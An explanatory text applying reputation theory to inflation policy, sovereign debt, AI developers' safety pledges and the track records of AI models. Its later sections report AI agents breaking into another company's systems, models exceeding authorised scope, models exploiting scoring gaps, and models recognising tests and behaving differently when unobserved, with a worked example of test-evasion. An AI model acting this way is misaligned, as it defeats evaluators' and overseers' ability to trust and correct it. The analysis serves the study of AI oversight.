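A tough new policymaker causes a recession in the first year, because wages were set for 4 per cent inflation and prices do not rise. Each later year has an even chance of another recession. Under the payoffs in the table, a tough policymaker's term is worth −5 on average and a weak one's is worth −4. Backus and Driffill likewise concluded that an attempt to reduce inflation can cause a recession even if prices are perfectly flexible.

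A longer term makes the start easier for a new policymaker. In a ten-year term with the same prior, a weak policymaker would keep inflation low for the first five years, and wage-setters would expect low inflation for the first six.

In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Regime Change* (Backus and Driffill, 1984), wage-setters also act strategically, and their refusal to moderate their demands increases the loss of output. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, objected that this assumption fits an economy with a single national union. When thousands of people set wages separately, none can influence policy by bluffing, so each makes the best forecast they can.

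### Reputation rises but expectations do not fall

In Barro's version, the tough policymaker has bound itself to zero inflation, and people expect an average of the possible rates. The weak policymaker imitates the tough one for certain at first and then begins to randomise. With n periods left in this later phase, its reputation is (1/(2δ))ⁿ if it has not yet inflated. Expected inflation is

(1 − 1/(2δ)) × b/a.

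In a ten-year term with δ = 0.9, a prior of 0.1, and the same 4 per cent temptation, nobody expects any inflation for the first six years. Over the last four, the reputation of a policymaker who keeps inflation at zero rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.31 and 0.56, yet expected inflation stays between 1.6 and 1.8 per cent. People become more confident that the policymaker is committed, but they also think a weak one is more likely to give in soon, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

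Barro found this result puzzling, and it held approximately when he changed the cost function. A committed policymaker suffers years of surprisingly low inflation, yet expectations do not fall. The pattern could also mislead an economist studying the data, because forecasters would seem to overestimate inflation year after year when they were correctly allowing for a small chance of a large surprise.

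### Proving toughness at once

Vickers (1986), in *Signalling in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, replaced the policymaker who is bound to low inflation with a "dry" one, who merely dislikes inflation more than the other, "wet" type does. A dry policymaker may choose to show its type by setting inflation so low that a wet one would not copy it.

For example, suppose b is 2 for a dry policymaker and 4 for a wet one, so that they prefer inflation of 2 and 4 per cent respectively. There are two periods and δ is 0.9. If the public mistakes a wet policymaker for a dry one, it expects second-period inflation to be two points lower, which is worth 7.2 to the policymaker today. A wet policymaker will therefore imitate any first-period rate above about 0.2 per cent. To show that it is dry, the dry policymaker has to lower inflation to that rate, which reduces its payoff by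 1.6, but being believed raises its payoff by 3.6.

If people initially thought the two types equally likely, they would have expected inflation of about 2.1 per cent. Unemployment therefore rises in the first period, but by the second everyone knows that the policymaker is dry. In Barro's model, doubt about the policymaker's type can last for most of a term. As Rogoff remarked, a seemingly minor choice about how to model the tough type changes the equilibrium, and it is unclear where the public's prior beliefs come from.

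### Promises about taxes

Governments face the same temptation with investment. In an example from *Reputation in Dynamic Games* (Celentani and Pesendorfer, 1996), a household can spend half a unit once to create capital that produces one unit in every later period. The government needs revenue, and taxing labour is wasteful, so it would rather tax capital once it exists. Households foresee this and never invest. Without commitment types, this is the only equilibrium outcome, however patient everyone is.

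If households think the government might be committed to keeping taxes on capital low, a very patient government can do almost as well as it would with a binding promise. Unlike a single patient opponent, each household is too small for the government to notice, so households need not fear punishment and respond only to the taxes they expect. But because capital lasts, they must expect low taxes for many years before they will invest.

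The guarantee can fail if a mistaken belief does permanent damage. Suppose a government wants to open its markets to foreign competition, which domestic firms can survive only if they have already invested. Firms that doubt that it will do so do not invest. When the government first opens the markets, they learn that it was serious, but they go out of business before they can invest.

### The Federal Reserve's lost and recovered reputation

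King and Lu (2025), in *Evolving Reputation for Commitment*, estimated how confident Americans were that their policymakers could keep to an announced inflation plan. In their model, a committed policymaker follows the plan, while an opportunistic one chooses inflation afresh each quarter and ignores the future. The public sees only actual inflation, which differs from what the policymaker intended because of random errors.

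King and Lu inferred this reputation from professional forecasts made between 1968 and 2024. They assumed that temporary cost increases mainly affect forecasts for the next quarter, while reputation also affects more distant ones. The estimated probability of commitment fell from about 0.7 in 1969 to nearly zero by the end of 1980, and was above 0.8 after 2000. The model tracked actual inflation somewhat better than the forecasters' own one-quarter-ahead predictions, although King and Lu had not used inflation data to estimate it.

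The recovery began under Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1979 to 1987. According to the estimates, reputation rose from below 0.1 in 1981 to over 0.4 by the end of the 1982–83 recession, while inflation fell from about 10 to 4 per cent. In 1981 and 1982, the model's committed policymaker aimed for inflation two or three percentage points below what an opportunistic one would have chosen. Like Vickers's dry policymaker, it did so partly to show its type. When King and Lu removed this motive from the model, inflation fell much more slowly and reputation stayed near 0.2.

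The estimate depends on the model, and other explanations fit the same episode. People may have inferred a new inflation target from the data without considering whether policymakers could commit to it. King and Lu's test of their mechanism gives it moderate support. They related changes in ten-year inflation forecasts to inflation surprises between 1991 and 2024. Allowing the response to vary with reputation, as their theory predicts, raised the share of variation explained from 16 to 25 per cent. However, they measured reputation from the same ten-year forecasts, so the test is not fully independent.

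Words alone seem to have persuaded few people. Professional forecasts hardly changed when the press reported on the Federal Reserve's efforts to reduce inflation, no matter how determined the Fed appeared.

The inflation of 2021–22 tested a central bank with a much better record. Inflation forecasts for the next quarter rose well above those for three quarters ahead, as they had during the oil shocks of the 1970s. In King and Lu's model, such a gap mainly indicates temporary cost increases. *Keeping up with the Curve* (Menon, 2026) explains long-run expectations since the war with a different kind of learning, in which people infer from policy decisions how much policymakers care about stabilising inflation.

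Martinez Bruera (2026) finds that a central bank known for disliking inflation always benefits from that reputation, but that to maintain it, the bank should react more strongly to shocks than if it ignored the effect on beliefs. When costs rise, it accepts a larger fall in output to keep inflation lower.

### Why would a country repay its debts?

When a government refuses to pay foreign creditors, they can often seize little of its property. Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz argued in 1981 that governments repay so that they can borrow again.

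Suppose a country's harvest alternates between $140 billion in good years and $60 billion in bad ones, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. In a bad year, the country borrows $100 billion. In the next good year, it repays $105 billion and borrows $60 billion, and in the following bad year it repays $63 billion and borrows $100 billion again. It can then spend $95 billion in good years and $97 billion in bad ones.

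If a country that defaults can never borrow or save abroad again, defaulting in a good year lets it spend 140 now but only 60 next year. If equal percentage changes in spending matter equally to the country, it prefers to repay when its discount factor is above about 0.81.

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff replied in 1989 that this argument fails if the defaulter can still save abroad. Suppose the country defaults in a good year, when it owes 105. Instead of paying its creditors 45, net of the new loan, it deposits 40 in a foreign bank and spends the other 5. In the bad year, it withdraws 42, whereas its creditors would have provided only 37. It is 5 better off in each year and can repeat the cycle for ever.

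Lenders can foresee this, so they will not let the debt reach 105. The same calculation applies to any maximum debt, so they will not lend at all. If harvests are unpredictable, the country needs insurance instead of a simple deposit. It can pay in advance, so the insurer does not have to trust it. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to governments must depend on direct penalties, such as interference with the defaulter's trade.

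The argument assumes that default affects only the country's reputation as a borrower. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe pointed out in 1998 that default may also make the government look untrustworthy to others, such as its own workers. In the example, the country repays if this distrust would cost it more than 5 a year. The distrust arises only if people believe that a government that cheats creditors would cheat them too, which is plausible in some cases but not all.

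Manuel Amador and Christopher Phelan modeled sovereign default in 2021, building on Phelan's earlier model of governments whose type changes without outsiders seeing it. A committed government cannot default, while an opportunistic one defaults whenever that suits it. Lenders offer credit because the government may be committed, and charge enough interest to cover the risk that it is opportunistic. The opportunistic government borrows just as the committed one would, then defaults at an unpredictable time. Afterwards, lenders gradually regain confidence because a committed government may have taken over, and the country can borrow more at lower rates.

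Amador and Phelan explain why lending exists without claiming that an opportunistic government will always repay. Their committed type follows a fixed rule. King and Lu criticise this assumption because it leaves out any deliberate effort by a trustworthy government to prove itself.

### What lenders remember

In a 2007 book, Michael Tomz examined three centuries of lending. New borrowers paid higher interest than countries with good records, and the difference shrank as they repaid. Investors' opinion of a country improved more when it kept paying through a depression than when it paid in good times. Tomz found little sign that creditors relied on military force or trade sanctions, which counts against Bulow and Rogoff's alternative explanation.

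Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch studied 180 debt restructurings between 1970 and 2010. Countries that imposed larger losses on creditors later paid higher interest and took longer to return to the market. Studies that treated all defaults alike had often found only small or brief penalties. The link between larger losses and harsher penalties fits a reputation model in which worse conduct is stronger evidence of a bad type. But governments that impose large losses may also have weaker economies, and lenders would charge them more for that reason alone.

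### Records, laws and collateral

Forecasts and interest rates show how much people trust a promise, but not whether they trust the promiser's character or the institutions that constrain it. Cases where only one of the two changed are more informative. The Federal Reserve's legal independence changed little between 1980 and 1987, so it cannot explain most of the recovery that King and Lu estimate. The European Central Bank had no record when it took charge of the euro in 1999. A treaty protected its independence from the start, and some economists urged it to copy the German central bank's strategy in the hope of also acquiring that bank's reputation.

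A central bank's legal independence is a promise that politicians may break. In March 2021, President Erdoğan dismissed the governor of Turkey's central bank, despite its formal independence, two days after the bank raised its main interest rate to 19 per cent. The bank began cutting rates that September, and official inflation passed 80 per cent the following year, though higher world energy prices also contributed. Rogoff saw institutions as a compromise between binding policymakers and leaving them free to respond to unforeseen events, so some reliance on reputation is likely to remain.

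Courts and collateral matter more for foreign debt than for inflation. After Argentina's default in 2001, a New York court barred it from paying the creditors who had accepted new bonds unless it also paid those who had refused them. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with most of the remaining creditors in 2016. When the United States lent to Mexico in 1995, it required the revenue from Mexican oil exports to pass through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Mexico repaid early, but because the loan was secured, this revealed less about Mexico's type than repaying an unsecured loan would have.

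## AI developers' voluntary safety commitments

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of safety promises to governments and the public. No law enforces most of these promises, so a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. It is often harder to tell whether an AI developer has broken a safety promise than whether a government has missed a bond payment.

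### What the companies promised

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them the following year. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The companies intended to follow these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

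Sixteen companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Tech Monitor, they promised to publish frameworks for assessing the risks of new models and to stop developing any product whose risks they could not mitigate.

Companies give up the most by keeping a promise to stop development, and the leading ones have retreated from it. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework for developing its Claude models, without its earlier pledge to pause unilaterally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and some companies now make pausing depend on what their competitors do.

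New promises followed in September 2026, after autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. OpenAI also decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

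On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of getting problems fixed. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

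### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the whole team settled the quarter of cases on which the two disagreed.

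The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies reported on their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

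This is roughly what reputation theory would predict, since a company gains no reputation from precautions that nobody can see. But the scoring method would also produce some of this pattern, because a company may protect its weights well and have good reasons to keep the details secret. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, saying what they did to meet each one.

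Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The members may have been protecting a shared reputation, but they also include the largest developers, which have more to report and more people to write the reports.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish something. The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks these commitments, found that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep some part of it. Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. In July 2026, more than two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish one.

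The institute's index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades reflect many things besides promise-keeping, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and each expert decided how to weight them. The index's account of the abandoned pause pledges, which led its reviewers to complain of a "moving goalpost", is more useful here than the grades.

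### What happened to "employee-like access"

Altman's promise in September was specific enough to compare with what OpenAI did next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would assess the company's work from the inside. They will have access to some of OpenAI's source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months.

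Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

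Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI had linked it to the White House accord and had not mentioned the earlier pledge. The accord calls only for an independent evaluator, so the programme can satisfy it without meeting Altman's commitment. If a company can choose which promise people judge it by, it may never have to announce that it has dropped the harder one.

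An earlier review shows that outside access is useful but limited. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

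Apollo has since secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers of a favourable report can at least learn what the assessors were not allowed to see.

### Who is watching, and what they can do

Reputation can discipline a company only if somebody observes its conduct and can respond in a way that matters to it. AI developers have several audiences.

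| Audience | What it can observe | How it can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Company reports, and failures after release | Buy from another developer |
| Staff | Much of what happens inside the company | Object, resign or alert outsiders |
| Investors | Accounts, disclosures and public incidents | Sell their shares or refuse new money |
| Governments | Company disclosures and their own tests | Restrict a release, sue or legislate |
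| Rival developers | Published policies and released models | Take similar care, or move faster |

Governments can respond most strongly. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A good record may make a government less inclined to use such powers, but then the law is part of what disciplines the company.

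Staff know the most about whether a company keeps its promises, but speaking out can harm them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Investors may push a company to keep its promises or to break them. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* dates Anthropic's stock-market listing to 19 November 2026. The listing gave Anthropic shareholders who would dislike a scandal but might also dislike a long and expensive pause.

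Many people whom an AI accident might harm belong to none of these groups. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect companies to invest too little in preventing harm to third parties because that harm costs the company less than it costs society.

An AI developer would want to imitate a committed type that its customers reward. The firm in the product-choice game imitates a type committed to high effort because its customers reward effort. A business that buys an AI model will pay more for one that keeps its data safe. It gains little from a developer's willingness to pause for the sake of strangers, and a pause would make it wait longer for the next model. A developer might therefore earn an excellent reputation with its customers without becoming any more likely to pause.

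The company gains from appearing careful enough that the government sees no need for a new law. It may then profit most by being only slightly more careful than it must be to keep the government from acting, much as the firm would like to commit to high effort only slightly more than half the time.

### Company reports and audits

If outsiders see only a company's own safety report, and a careless company can publish the same report as a careful one, the two are observationally equivalent. Gossner's method therefore sets no limit on how long outsiders may doubt a careful company.

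Now suppose there is an audit every year. A careful company passes 95 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent of the time. Outsiders start with a probability of μ = 0.01 that the company is committed to taking care, and they withhold trust unless they think care is more than 50 per cent likely. A company that always takes care can then expect at most about 39 years of doubt. If the auditors have enough access to fail a careless company 90 per cent of the time, the maximum falls to about ten years.

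The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether assessors can talk to employees. An audit that almost every company passes barely improves a careful company's reputation. Even a good annual audit builds reputation slowly compared with the pace of AI development, which is a reason to assess companies more often.

Outsiders also learn from accidents, including the one at Hugging Face. Askell and colleagues warn that waiting for failures exposes the public to them and that some might be irreversible. Independent tests of released models, such as those the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing in December 2026, can reveal problems earlier, but they cannot show whether a company followed its own procedures.

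Voluntary reporting can also hurt a candid company's reputation. A company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour will find more of it than one that hardly looks. If customers and politicians treat every published problem as a sign of a bad developer, even a careful company has reason to search less or report less. It is like the honest mechanic, who looks worse each time he correctly replaces an engine. Auditors can reduce this problem by reporting how thoroughly each company searched.

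### When one breach is worth the cost

A company may keep its promises for years and still break one if the gain is large enough. Suppose it earns 1 a year as long as people trust it. By breaking a promise it can gain G immediately, but nobody will trust it again and it will earn nothing afterwards. It should keep the promise only if G is no more than 1/(1 − δ), where δ is its annual discount factor. If δ is 0.95, G would have to exceed 20 years of ordinary profit for the company to gain by breaking the promise.

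A much smaller gain can make a breach worthwhile if the competition might end soon. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each year that some developer takes a decisive lead, after which a reputation for safety earns nothing. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and a gain of just over four years of profit is enough. If the breach itself would secure the decisive lead, losing people's trust afterwards might not matter.

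Askell and colleagues make a similar point informally. They write that if AI advances very rapidly, responsible development may be more like a one-shot game than a repeated one, which weakens the incentive to cooperate. But they regard the idea of a race with a definite end as speculative. If developers keep competing indefinitely, or if being first gives little advantage, a good reputation keeps its value. Much of the disagreement about voluntary commitments therefore depends on how people expect the technology to develop.

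Keeping a promise when little is at stake is also weak evidence that a developer will keep one when much is at stake, as in Andreoni and Samuelson's model of rising stakes. Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its AI model without restrictions is stronger evidence than a published framework, because the company lost the contract.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Dropping a planned release is expensive, but even a company interested only in profit might hold back a model that did not stay within its instructions. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, so the delay was short.

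### Rivals who may not reciprocate

Even a company that would like to be careful may cut corners if it expects others to do so. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them take care but each is tempted to save time. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. The company should be careful if

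pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is its payoff if both companies are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only the rival is careful, and d if neither is.

Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 1. The company will be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. If getting ahead of a careful rival becomes more valuable, so c rises to 3.8, the company needs to be more than 83 per cent sure. If instead being the only careful company becomes less harmful, so b rises to 0.5 with c still at 3, it needs to be only a little over 33 per cent sure. A law or a large customer that rewards care can therefore make cooperation possible between companies that do not trust each other much.

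If c is greater than a and d is greater than b, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and in a single round neither has reason to cooperate, however confident it is that its rival will. In repeated play, the chance that a rival follows tit-for-tat can still sustain cooperation, but a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating.

No AI developer has offered to make that opening move. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said that they could support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that such a pause would begin only if several companies in different countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. If every developer waits for the others, none ever shows that it would keep its commitment.

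Developers sometimes copy each other's safety promises. Altman made his pledge about evaluators in response to Anthropic's. But a promise is much easier to match than conduct, and OpenAI's programme has so far provided less access than Altman described.

### Revised policies and new leaders

Anthropic changed its policy openly rather than keeping the pledge on paper and secretly ignoring it. The change affects two reputations the company might have, one for being willing to pause and one for being honest about its policies.

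Suppose outsiders initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a company would really pause. They believe that a company that would pause has a 0.1 probability of withdrawing its pledge, and any other company a 0.5 probability. If the company withdraws its pledge, their estimate of the chance that it would pause falls to 0.03/0.38, or about 8 per cent. However, a dishonest company would have less reason to withdraw a pledge that it could quietly break. Outsiders might therefore think the company less cautious than before but more honest.

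This is a good reason not to treat a revised policy as a broken promise, but it also limits what the original promise was worth. If a company can withdraw a pledge whenever it likes, it has promised only that it will either pause or say that it won't. Withdrawing may do little damage to a company's reputation if several companies do so at around the same time, since they share the blame, like managers who all make the same bad investment. Requiring a fixed period of notice before withdrawal would make such pledges stronger, because a company could not drop a pledge just as it was about to apply.

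A promise also depends on who can change it. The institute's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from being able to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. A new chief executive may have different priorities, so a company's record under the previous one is weaker evidence of what it will do next. According to Mowshowitz, Nvidia was looking for a new chief executive less than two months after its leader signed the White House accord.

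### Whether reputation is enough

Askell and colleagues make a good case that reputation can help. Companies that expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years have reason to protect their reputations. Developers that deal with each other repeatedly can also build trust, and a company that is open about its conduct makes it easier for others to cooperate. Askell and colleagues analyse companies as if they cared only about profit, but think that the people who run and work for them also care about doing good.

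The embedded assessments fit this view, since no law required OpenAI to accept them and Mowshowitz thinks the organisations it chose are credible. ITPro, however, attributes the decision to political pressure. If OpenAI was mainly trying to avoid regulation, the programme shows that a reputation with governments matters, and the programme might shrink if the threat of regulation went away.

Wang and colleagues emphasise the weaknesses of relying on voluntary action: companies face no penalty for breaking a commitment, often nobody checks whether they keep it, and a public promise can give the impression of action when nothing has changed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would need to accompany them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat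 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the latest safety index was a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

Some developers now accept part of this argument. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since set out what he thinks AI legislation should include, along with steps his company has taken on its own.

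An audit shows how a company behaves, but it changes the company's incentives only if somebody acts on the result. A law can supply the penalty, but a regulator needs information from inside the company to know when to apply it. Askell and colleagues compare two older industries that tried to regulate themselves. American nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, and a government regulator monitors the scheme and can impose sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such agreement with a regulator and is generally thought to have been less successful.

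## The track records of AI models and agents

A developer that keeps its promises may still release a model that behaves badly. An AI agent is a model that can take actions such as making payments, and a business that lets one do its purchasing needs to know whether the agent will stay within its instructions. Reputation theory assumes a player with one history and one type, but it is unclear who that player is when a model does the work.

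### Whose record is it?

All copies of a model run on the same weights, so one copy's behavior is evidence about the others. A popular model can do more work in a day than a tailor does in a lifetime, but most of it happens in private conversations that other customers cannot see.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each earn 1 per period as long as people trust them. A copy can gain an extra 1 by cheating, but people who discover this will no longer trust any copy. If the copies act to maximise their total earnings, a copy that cheats alone gains the group 1 and loses it 1,000 in each later period. If all of them cheat at once, the group gains 1,000 for the same loss, so they are no better deterred than a single firm. The second case matters because copies of one model are likely to respond to the same opportunity in the same way.

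The name on a product doesn't always identify the model behind it. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. An agent's conduct also depends on its tools and instructions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, model version, permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour.

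A new version of a model is like a change of owner that customers can partly see, because they know that the model has changed but not how much its behaviour has. Suppose customers are 95 per cent sure that the current version is reliable, and think there is a 70 per cent chance that the next one will behave the same way. If it behaves differently, they give it an even chance of being reliable. Their confidence that the new version is reliable is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 82 per cent.

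Behaviour can change greatly between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers often replace a model partly to correct its faults, whereas replacement in the theory is usually random. A developer's record of fixing problems may therefore predict its next model's behaviour better than the last model's record does.

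### Testing a model instead of waiting

A tailor's customers have to wait for his record to build up, but outsiders can test a model in thousands of situations before they rely on it. For example, Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the assigned task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

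Developers also publish descriptions of how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, for instance, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Such a document describes the type the developer was trying to create. Training may not have produced that type, so outsiders still need tests.

Tests are much less informative if a model can recognise them. Suppose a reliable model never misbehaves, while an unreliable one misbehaves in 20 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. Outsiders initially think the two types equally likely. The table shows the probability they should give to a model being unreliable after it passes every test.

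| Share of tests an unreliable model recognises | After 20 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | less than 0.01% |
| Half | 11% | less than 0.01% |
| Nine in ten | 40% | 12% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

If an unreliable model recognises every test, it behaves just like a reliable one whenever it is checked, so more tests of the same kind do not help to tell the two apart. A failed test would still prove that the model was unreliable.

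Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*, by showing them 746 transcripts and asking where each came from. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The study doesn't show whether models notice tests unprompted or act differently because of them.

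Anthropic has tried to measure whether models act on their awareness of being tested. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge model scores whether this awareness affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

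OpenAI similarly reports in its system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

These findings make good test results harder to interpret. In one test, OpenAI hid a second answer in the test software to see whether a model would take it. GPT-6 Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the trap was probably easy to recognise, and that at least half the time Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

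Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed what the test measured succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match the test to real cases only roughly.

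A model may reason about its own reputation. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's model rejecting an act of sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is a good reason to behave well in a test, but it would not apply to sabotage that nobody was likely to discover.

One remedy is to make tests so realistic that the model can never rule out that it is being tested. This would discipline the model on real tasks, as the chance of a surprise audit disciplines a company. In OpenAI's study, the models already mentioned being tested in 5 to 24 per cent of real cases, compared with 57 to 84 per cent of test cases. Another remedy is to monitor real use, which gives the model an ordinary track record but reveals a fault only after it has occurred.

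### Language models in repeated games

In a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 responded to the other player's record in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. If the other player defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, but it was more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes. Lenders in the laboratory lending game likewise had more reason to forgive a default if borrowers could default by accident.

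The evidence on how models respond to known endings is mixed. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large tended to cooperate more as repeated prisoner's dilemmas went on. Kreps and colleagues' model predicts the opposite when players know which round is the last, but the language models knew this in only some of the games. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in 2025 in which every match had a fixed chance of ending after each round. Google's models cooperated much less when matches were likely to be short, while OpenAI's mostly kept cooperating.

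*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had models play users, developers and regulators. GPT-4o's choices changed when the same three players met for ten rounds. In the user role, it tended to trust developers when the cost of regulation and the risk were both low. Mistral Large's choices changed less with repetition.

More recent models also differ from each other. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of identical models played six games. One was a weakest-link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest contribution. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 always earned 5, while copies of Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.44 and copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 0.62. Reputation may not explain Claude's success, because identical copies may make the same choice without learning anything about each other. In a game about sharing a restaurant bill, Claude trusted the other players more than twice as much as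 the other models did, but earned no more than GPT-5.2 and less than Llama.

It is hard to tell from such games whether a model builds a reputation in the theory's sense. Experimenters can pay human players, but they usually tell a model to value points. Models' training data also covers the prisoner's dilemma, so they may repeat textbook strategies. A better test would have a model play the borrower in Camerer and Weigelt's lending game, vary the share of honest borrowers and the payoff from default, and check whether the model's defaults change as the theory predicts.

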